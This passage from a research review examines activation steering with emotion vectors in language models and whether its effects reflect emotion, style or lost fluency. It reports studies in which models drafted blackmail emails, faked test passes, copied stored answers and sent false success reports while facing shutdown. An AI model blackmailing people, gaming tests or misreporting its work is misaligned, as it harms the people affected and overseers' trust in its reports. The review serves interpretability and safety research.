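Steering against "nervous" also increased blackmail, but the text became confident and composed, with few moral doubts, so the results don't fit a single style of writing. They don't fit a simple scale of valence either, because steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. These reductions show that steering doesn't automatically cause more blackmail, which partly makes up for the missing random-direction control.

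Text without visible emotion could also come from a model that represents an emotion and conceals it. To look for this, Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues in which a speaker hides one emotion and displays another. In one, a man who desperately needed a promotion calmly praises the colleague who got it. With 15 emotions, there were 210 pairs of hidden and displayed emotion, and each pair had 100 dialogues. The researchers computed a vector for each hidden emotion as a difference of averages.

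The resulting vectors responded mainly to denial and evasion. In one scene, a man owes money to someone who has threatened to kill him. He says he is afraid when the model is not steered, but with the vector for hidden fear he says, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." The researchers concluded that these vectors represent the deflection of an emotion rather than a lasting inner state, and named them emotion deflection vectors.

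The vector for deflected anger became active while the model drafted a polite blackmail email, and the ordinary "angry" vector was much less active. Yet steering with deflection vectors had modest or insignificant effects on blackmail. If these vectors represented a hidden anger that drives blackmail, adding them should have increased it.

This result is also evidence against a purely verbal explanation. According to the logit lens, the deflection vectors for unpleasant emotions promote words for those emotions. Promoting emotion words is therefore not enough to cause a large rise in blackmail. The researchers don't report steering with deflection vectors on the coding tasks, so a concealed emotion could still explain the cheating in the plain transcript.

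### A Llama reproduction with the opposite effect

Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, repeated the preference test on Llama 3.1 8B with a new set of 205,200 stories. The vectors tracked preferences about as well as in Claude, but steering had almost no effect on average:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant vector's correlation with preference | 0.71 (blissful) | 0.70 (content) |
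| "Hostile" vector's correlation with preference | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Elo shift from steering with the pleasant vector | +212 | −4.6 |
| Elo shift from steering with the "hostile" vector | −303 | +0.7 |
| Correlation across 35 vectors between tracking and shift | 0.85 | −0.962 |

Only 3 of the 35 vectors moved Llama's ratings in the expected direction. Hong offers two explanations. First, pleasant vectors raised Llama's ratings of helpful activities but lowered its ratings of unsafe and unpleasant ones by more, which Hong attributes to safety training. Second, Llama's ratings lie closer together, so any shift should be smaller.

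Neither explanation is sufficient. Hong estimates that Claude's range of ratings is about 3.6 times as wide as Llama's. Dividing Claude's shifts by 3.6 gives about +59 and −84, far from Llama's −4.6 and +0.7. The ratio is probably too high, because Llama's range comes from category averages and Claude's from individual activities.

Safety training can't by itself explain why the direction reversed, because Hong's earlier, smaller run on the same model didn't show the reversal. That run, which used 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, gave a correlation of +0.868, and all ten vectors checked had the expected effect.

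The choice of layer may explain why the effect was so small. Hong steered at layer 21, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Sofroniew and colleagues used that depth for most of their analyses, but they ran the preference test at the middle layers and found little steering effect elsewhere. In Claude, the vectors correlated with preference even at layers where steering had little effect, so the good correlations in Llama don't show that layer 21 was suitable for steering.

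Hong treats the correlation of −0.962 as confirmation of a strong causal structure, but the underlying shifts are tiny. An activity 4.6 points behind another would still win 49.3 percent of comparisons. Hong also steered with the 35 vectors that tracked preference most closely, so most had either a strongly positive or a strongly negative link to it. A small but consistent difference between these two groups would be enough to produce a high correlation.

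The reproduction better supports the evidence on detection. Hong varied numbers, including the Tylenol dose, in six kinds of prompt and measured the activation of four emotion vectors. Activation moved in the expected direction in 19 of the 24 combinations of prompt type and vector.

### When calm and confidence increase cheating

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post, describes a similar test on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. The model has failed seven times at a coding task and faces being shut down if it fails again, but a forbidden shortcut is available. The researcher steered with "calm" and "confident" vectors together, at a strength of 0.15, and collected 50 replies per setting. These are the rates of cheating:

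| Shortcut | Against calm and confident | No steering | Towards calm and confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a variable that fakes a pass | 4% | 26% | 44% |
| Copying a stored answer | 0% | 46% | 8% |
| Sending a false report of success | not tested | 56% | 43% |

The first row seems to contradict the finding that calm reduces cheating in Claude, but it resembles the rise in blackmail when Sofroniew and colleagues steered against "nervous". In the second row, steering in either direction reduces cheating, which could happen if any strong steering disrupted the shortcut. The same vectors can therefore have different effects on two tasks that seem alike, so the results from Claude's seven tasks may not generalise.

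The labels are also doubtful, because the "calm" and "confident" vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.88. With "calm" alone at 0.15, the model took the first shortcut in 22 percent of replies, compared with 44 percent for the combination. Adding confidence might explain the difference, but so might stronger steering. If the researcher added two vectors of equal length, the combined vector was √(2 + 2 × 0.88), or about 1.9, times as long as either one.

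A direction with no emotional label also changed the rate of cheating. The researcher made it from 100 pairs of stories about an agent acting with or without permission, and removed the part along the "calm" vector. On one version of the false-report task, the model cheated 65 percent of the time without steering, 20 percent at a strength of −0.1, and 72 percent at +0.1. So a vector's effect on cheating doesn't show that the vector works through emotion.

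The post is weak evidence for any exact rate. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models. It covers one small model and reports no control that steers in a random direction. Two judge models' ratings of which replies were cheating matched only moderately, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The unsteered cheating rate on the first task was 26 percent in the main experiment and 80 percent in a later one, with Claude Sonnet scoring both.

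### Political answers

In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models answering the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. They first ran a diagnostic test on the emotion vectors. Of three models, only Mistral 7B had vectors that passed and answers that varied enough to study. Qwen 2.5 7B gave fixed answers to 89 percent of the statements, and Gemma 2 9B to 95 percent.

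Steering Mistral toward pleasant emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left, and steering it toward unpleasant ones moved them to the right. In all 84 steered conditions, the shifts were too small or too scattered to change the ranking of parties by how closely they matched the model.

The questionnaire asks people to agree, disagree or stay neutral, so writing style is unlikely to affect the result much, but a tendency to agree could. If pleasant vectors make "agree" more likely, and agreement more often counts as a left-wing answer, the model will appear to move left without any change in its political views. Rewording half the statements so that agreement means the opposite would test this. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* reports a steering effect that disappeared under a reversed coding of the answers, which is a reason to run the test.

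Hollbeck and colleagues also built a vector by contrasting duty-based with consequence-based moral reasoning. It shifted Mistral's answers to moral questions but not its answers on either political test, which makes it less likely that the shifts under emotion steering are a side effect of steering in general.

### Removing a suspected shortcut

Researchers can test whether an emotion vector *v* affects behaviour through something other than emotion, such as persistence, by removing that component and steering again. If *s* is a unit vector for the suspected factor, they steer with *v*′, which is *v* minus its component along *s*. The story-based vectors were cleaned up with the same kind of subtraction.

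Suppose the "desperate" vector *v* has length 1 and consists of 0.6 units of persistence and 0.8 units of everything else. Removing persistence leaves a vector *v*′ of length 0.8, which might have a weaker effect just because it is shorter. It should therefore be compared with 0.8*v*, the original vector shortened to the same length. If 0.8*v* raises cheating from 30 to 60 percent and *v*′ raises it only to 35, most of the effect depended on persistence. If *v*′ also raises it to 60, persistence wasn't needed.

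The same method would help with the other results. Removing a general direction for pleasantness from the "blissful" and "proud" vectors would show whether they still affect preferences, and whether their effects differ. For the political questionnaire, researchers would remove a direction for agreement instead.

Later layers can bring back what the researcher has taken out. In *Emotion steering moves cheat*, the permission vector had no "calm" component by construction. When the researcher analysed the replies written under that vector, activations had nevertheless moved 3.4 units towards "calm" and 2.8 towards "confident", compared with 7.2 along the permission direction itself. To block this route, a researcher would have to remove *s* from the activations at every later layer:

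*h* ← *h* − (*h*·*s*)*s*

This stronger intervention could damage useful behaviour too. A model with no representation of persistence might give up on solvable problems, so the researcher would also need to measure the model's success on ordinary coding tasks.

Choosing *s* is also difficult, because a direction that predicts cheating may not cause it. The same post reports an attempt to suppress a direction that distinguished cheating replies from honest ones. Averaged across three settings, the cheating rate didn't change when one judge model scored the replies and fell by 9 percentage points when the other did, with nearly all of that fall in one setting. Researchers should therefore check that steering with a suspected shortcut alone changes the behaviour before they remove it.

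## Whether loss of fluency explains the effects

Loss of fluency explains some of what researchers score as emotion in steered text. Strong steering can make a model repeat itself, become incoherent or swear in fragments, and readers and classifiers can mistake any of these for strong feeling. Loss of fluency doesn't explain every effect, because some vectors change a text one way when added and the opposite way when subtracted, while the text stays fluent.

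### What a strong push does

Each layer rescales the residual-stream vector to a standard size before using it, so the vector affects the layer mostly through its direction. Suppose the activation *h* has length 10, and *v* has length 1 and is at right angles to *h*. At α = 1, the sum *h* + α*v* points almost in the direction of *h*, with a cosine similarity of 0.995. At α = 10, it points midway between *h* and *v*. At α = 100, its cosine similarity with *h* is 0.10, and later layers receive very little information about the prompt.

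Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that, as α grows without limit, the model's scores for the next token stop depending on the prompt and approach the scores that *v* alone would give. The logit lens gives roughly the same scores, so a model under extreme steering writes the words that the lens lists for its vector. At α = 200, the most likely tokens in their experiments included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for a joy vector, and "sadness" and "despair" for a depression vector. Such text would resemble reply (d) in the hotel example.

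Prediction gets worse long before that. For a simplified model and a small α, they derived the increase in cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

ΔCE ≈ ½*V*α²

Here *V* measures how unevenly the vector changes the scores of different tokens. The formula has no linear term in α because the unsteered model already predicts as well as it can, so steering in either direction makes it worse. Doubling a small α therefore quadruples the loss. Real models followed this curve when α was near zero, but the loss levelled off when α was large. This kind of damage behaves like the *q*α² term in the formula for changes in discourse.

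### How damage passes for emotion

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered two small models towards fear and sadness and scored the text with the same DistilRoBERTa classifier that several other teams used. One steered passage describes a baby as "a little bit of a mess" and then laments that "my daughter had died in this world". The classifier gave it a probability of 0.98 for sadness. A passage about a bear attack, with phrases such as "I don still coming back", scored 0.98 for fear. Both passages describe sad or frightening things, so the labels aren't wrong. But the scores are so close to the maximum that the broken grammar and contradictions can hardly have lowered them.

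Repetition can read as agitation, since frightened and angry people repeat themselves. Lost structure can read as informality. For example, a model that can't continue a numbered list will write loose fragments instead, and a judge may score these as casual even if the steering vector doesn't encode formality. Profanity reads as anger even when no one in the text has a reason to be angry.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, give an example that combines all three. They steered Llama 3.2 1B towards toxic language while it summarised an article on household energy bills. One summary shrinks to outbursts such as "The article is a joke", with half-finished words in quotation marks. The most strongly steered summary consists of a single swear word repeated many times.

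### Fluent joy and garbled anger

Choi and Weber's experiment on Llama 3 70B shows that steering at the same strength can affect two emotions differently. They trained a simple classifier to separate the model's activations on joyful and angry Reddit comments, and used the direction that best separated them as the steering vector. Moving one way along this direction steers towards joy, and the other way towards anger. They scaled the vector to length 1 and added it at a strength of 1, at the three layers where the classifier's accuracy had risen most. The prompt was only "Write one sentence.", so that any emotion would have to come from the steering.

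They also tried steering through neutral, combining a vector from the starting emotion to neutral with one from neutral to the target. In their analysis, pleasant and unpleasant emotions form the two arms of a V, with neutral at the point. Steering directly from joy to anger therefore crosses the gap between the arms, where the model's activations rarely fall.

Each condition produced 20 sentences, and three people who didn't know the conditions rated all 80 from 1 to 10:

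| Steered towards | Valence | Coherence | Recognisable words | Expletives among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, directly | 7.88 | 8.68 | 100% | 0% |
| Joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 | 99% | 0% |
| Anger, directly | 1.07 | 2.47 | 46% | 41% |
| Anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 | 53% | 43% |

The raters agreed completely on the direction of the effect. None rated an anger sentence above 3 for valence (pleasantness) or a joy sentence below 3. But the swear words alone could have led them to agree. The ratings also didn't measure anger specifically, and a string of expletives could equally express disgust or contempt.

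Steering through neutral did not restore coherence. It raised the share of recognisable words from 46 to 53 percent, but that difference is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be chance. It also may not have tested the idea. If both vectors are added at the same layer, the next layer receives only their sum, which is equivalent to adding a single vector in a different direction.

The two direct pushes were equally long, but only the one towards anger wrecked the text. Choi and Weber suggest that this push produces activations the model has never encountered, perhaps because safety training has weakened its handling of negative emotions. The model may also start closer to joy. Diallo's readers found unsteered replies far more joyful than angry, and from such a starting point an equal push towards anger would take the model further from its usual states. Choi and Weber collected no ratings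 of unsteered sentences, so we don't know how much of the joy was there before steering.

The generation settings may also have affected the garbling. A strong penalty on reusing tokens may have turned repeated swear words into misspelt fragments. Automatic filters for length, odd tokens and near-duplicates removed some sentences before anyone rated them, so the raw output may have been worse than the table shows.

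Studies that make claims about anger vectors should report coherence for anger separately, because the average across joy and anger, 5.4 here, describes neither. The experiment shows that this vector steers the model towards hostile vocabulary, but not that it can make the model write a coherent angry sentence. Because the experiment used only one strength, it also doesn't show that anger vectors always damage text. In Diallo's study, text mildly steered towards anger was about as comprehensible as unsteered text.

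### What steering costs when there is a task to do

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured the damage from steering with questions that have right answers. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a description of a behaviour into changes to sparse-autoencoder features. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through 171 multiple-choice questions, three from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. GPT-4o-mini rated each response's coherence from 1 to 5 and, on a similar scale, how well the response showed the requested behaviour.

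Steering the model to be "emotional and empathetic" cut its accuracy from 66.1 percent (113 right answers) to 33.3 percent (57), and left coherence at 1.8. Guessing among the four options would get 25 percent. (The paper's overall table gives slightly different accuracy without steering, 64.1 percent, and a coherence of 4.57.) Yet the judge's behaviour score for emotional behaviours like this one typically rose from about 1 to between 4 and 5, so barely coherent text could still score high for emotion.

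The damage wasn't specific to emotion, since steering towards "educational" answers also cut accuracy to 24.7 percent and coherence to 1.7. Steering towards "concise" answers left accuracy at 60.8 percent. Responses without the required answer tag were also marked wrong, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from lost formatting. The coherence scale covers organisation as well as grammar, so a score of 1.8 could reflect a loss of fluency, a change in discourse or both. The team tested only the tool's default strength, and a weaker setting might have preserved more of the accuracy.

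Braun and colleagues varied the steering strength in thirteen models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarised chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. The vectors were differences between averages for sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic. Quality fell as the strength increased. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the vector.

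The inventions matter for emotion steering because they can appear in readable text. The team checked 25 news summaries per setting by hand and found that Llama 3.2 1B contradicted the source in 4 without steering, in 10 when steered towards negative sentiment at a strength of 1.5, and in 9 when steered towards positive sentiment at the same strength. In one unsteered summary, the airline Finnair faced criticism on social media over its flights across Ukraine. In the positive version, Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Steering towards readability, which is closer to pure style, caused fewer contradictions.

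Steering toward toxicity gave results similar to Choi and Weber's for anger. Steering alone produced hardly any toxic language until the strength passed about 2, and by then the text was becoming incoherent. But adding an instruction to use toxic language to the prompt produced toxic summaries at moderate strengths without making the text completely incoherent. This suggests the incoherence comes partly from a conflict between the vector and the model's safety training. The same test would be easy to run for anger. If the steered sentences became coherent when the prompt was "Write one angry sentence.", then the anger direction itself would not be the cause of the incoherence.

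Steering one property mostly did not affect the others. Steering sentiment did not change readability or topic, and steering readability did not change sentiment, until the text broke down and all the scores moved unpredictably. The exception was toxicity. Steering towards it also made sentiment more negative, although steering towards negative sentiment did not make text toxic. These results are more reassuring than the broad shifts in discourse that Adarsh and colleagues found, but they cover only four properties and do not include formality, evidence or layout.

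### Controls and what each can miss

**Random directions.** Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, show why steering with an arbitrary vector of equal length is a necessary control. They steered OLMo 3.1 32B while it wrote stories, using a direction that predicts whether the next event will change the relationships between characters. Without steering, about 40 percent of events did. With 100 stories per condition, that share changed as follows, in percentage points:

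| Strength | Towards relationship events | Away from them | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.13 | −24.36 | −6.58 |
| 32 | +26.07 | −32.70 | −7.81 |

The language model that annotated the stories flagged none of those written under the random direction as degenerate, yet that direction caused about a quarter of the reduction that the chosen direction did. A random push can therefore shift an outcome without visibly breaking the text. The chosen direction still has a much larger effect, and it can raise the outcome as well as lower it. But the team tested only one random direction, which could by chance have had some connection to relationships. Testing dozens would show how much the effects of random directions normally vary.

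Vectors of equal length can reduce fluency by different amounts. At a strength of 32, five stories steered towards relationship events were degenerate. A random vector that makes text incoherent also won't fill it with emotion words, so the text will score low for anger even if an anger vector's high score comes entirely from repeated swearing. To test for this, researchers could strengthen a vector for an unemotional topic until it reduces coherence as much as the anger vector does, then have people judge whether the angry text has any content beyond its swear words.

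If loss of fluency explains an effect, the score should move in the same direction whether the researcher adds or subtracts the vector. This happened when Jung and colleagues tried their method on Gemma 4 31B at a strength of 8. The share of relationship events fell with either sign, by 11.7 and 13.9 points, and most of the stories were degenerate.

However, opposite effects can still come from a loss of fluency, because steering strongly in either direction along a vector can produce broken text, with different words in each direction. When Braun's team steered Llama strongly away from toxicity, the model produced loops containing "positive", "supportive" and "generous". A sentiment classifier would give the outputs from the two directions opposite scores, although neither is a usable summary. The anger and joy sentences have a related problem, because the text is broken in only one direction.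 The comparison is convincing only if the text is fluent in both directions.

Testing a range of steering strengths can show whether emotion rises before coherence falls. If it does, loss of fluency is unlikely to explain the rise. On a task that required a sad tone, Guardieiro and colleagues found that stronger difference-of-averages vectors raised success while fluency collapsed. Their own method, which increases the model's attention to an instruction, raised success with only a small, gradual loss of fluency, so a model can be made to write sad text that is still fluent. Averages over many prompts can still mislead. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt, so the same strength may have a mild effect on a complaint but make a recipe incoherent.

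Researchers can also weaken steering by applying it to fewer tokens. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered a random 70 percent of tokens, Llama kept more than three-quarters of the gain in fear and sadness. They measured fluency only on a toxicity task, where perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered.

**Perplexity.** For a text of *T* tokens, perplexity is e^*H*, where

*H* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | the prompt and earlier tokens)

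If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, perplexity is 20. Repetitive text can have low perplexity, as Macocco and colleagues pointed out. The opposite error is just as likely with emotion. A furious reply to a polite question will have high perplexity even if it is grammatical, because an unsteered model gives it a low probability. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reduces this problem by scoring text under a system prompt that favours the desired behaviour and comparing it with what the unsteered model writes under that prompt. Perplexity also tracked few of the discourse changes that Adarsh's team measured.

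**Human ratings of coherence.** People notice nonsense that a formula misses, and Diallo's study collected coherence ratings alongside its emotion scores. For Moshi's speech, a recogniser's word error rate served a similar purpose. But Choi and Weber's raters scored valence and coherence together, so disgust at a sentence could have lowered its coherence score. A reply in frantic fragments, like version (b) of the hotel complaint, may also get a low rating even though every fragment makes sense. Having separate groups rate valence and coherence would solve the first problem, and scoring grammar and organisation separately would help with the second.

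Prompting a model to sound angry shows how coherent its angry text can be without steering. Comparing prompted with steered text is fair only if the prompt produces as much emotion as the vector. In Sprejer's study, prompting left accuracy and coherence intact, but on average it raised the behaviour score only from 2.78 to 2.98, while steering raised it to 3.34. The match was better in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' study, where both methods had the same success rate and the steered text was less coherent.

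Repetition penalties complicate all these checks. They remove repetition, the most obvious sign of damage, without necessarily removing its cause. If the researchers used a penalty, a low repetition score is therefore weak evidence that steering left the model's fluency intact.

### Why dropping the broken replies doesn't solve the problem

A natural response is to discard incoherent text and score the rest. Suppose an unsteered model answers 100 prompts coherently and a classifier labels 10 of the replies angry. With an anger vector, it labels 60 angry, so the score has risen from 10 to 60 percent. Readers then sort the steered replies:

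| Steered replies | Number | Labelled angry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Broken | 60 | 52 | 87% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The score is only 20 percent among coherent replies. Most of the reported effect came from incoherent replies, and the remaining 10 points may not be the true effect of steering.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because steering affected which replies stayed coherent. The 40 coherent replies may come from prompts on which the vector had little effect, such as questions about descaling a kettle. The filter would then have removed the cases in which the vector worked best, and 10 points would underestimate the effect. Or the prompts may be mostly complaints, which the model would have answered angrily without steering. If 8 of the 10 originally angry replies were to these 40 prompts, the anger rate for those prompts was already 20 percent,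 and steering didn't raise it.

Comparing each steered reply with the unsteered reply to the same prompt gives the right baseline for the replies that stayed coherent, but it doesn't show how angry the other 60 would have been if they had stayed coherent too. Jung's team gives a similar warning about a filtered subset of their stories, and their main analysis keeps every output, counting stories without events as zero. At a steering strength of 32, the share of relationship events was 67 percent across all positively steered stories and 72 percent in the filtered subset.

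Measuring the share of *all* replies that are both coherent and angry avoids the selection. In the example, this share falls from 10 percent to 8, so the vector makes things slightly worse for someone who wants readable angry replies. To learn what the vector represents, it would be better to lower the strength until nearly every reply is coherent and then measure the anger again.

### Effects that appear while the text is still fluent

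Braun's team published one set of scores that shows what an effect without much damage looks like. They steered summaries towards simpler or more complex language, and a language model judged 250 summaries from 0 to 1:

| Strength | −5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Fluency | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

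Simplicity rises from 0.17 at a steering strength of −1 to 0.92 at 1. Loss of fluency can't explain this difference, because fluency hardly changes between those strengths and the effect reverses with the sign of the steering strength. At ±2 and beyond, fluency collapses. At 5, the simplicity score is lower than without steering, so someone who tested only that strength might conclude that the vector makes text more complex.

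Loss of fluency is a good explanation for the extreme ratings of Choi and Weber's anger sentences, and for toxicity that appears only as the text falls apart. It may also explain much of the increase in contradiction and ambiguity that Adarsh and colleagues saw when they pooled both directions of steering. It is a poor explanation for Diallo's fear vector, which raised fear sharply in text that readers still found fairly clear. It is also a poor explanation for the results of Sofroniew's coding task, because weak steering in opposite directions had opposite effects on cheating, and a model has to be working well to spot the pattern that makes cheating possible.

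Even if loss of fluency doesn't explain the effects, steering could still be changing style rather than emotion. The readability vector is designed to change style, and it passes the test of opposite signs at low strength as clearly as any emotion vector could.
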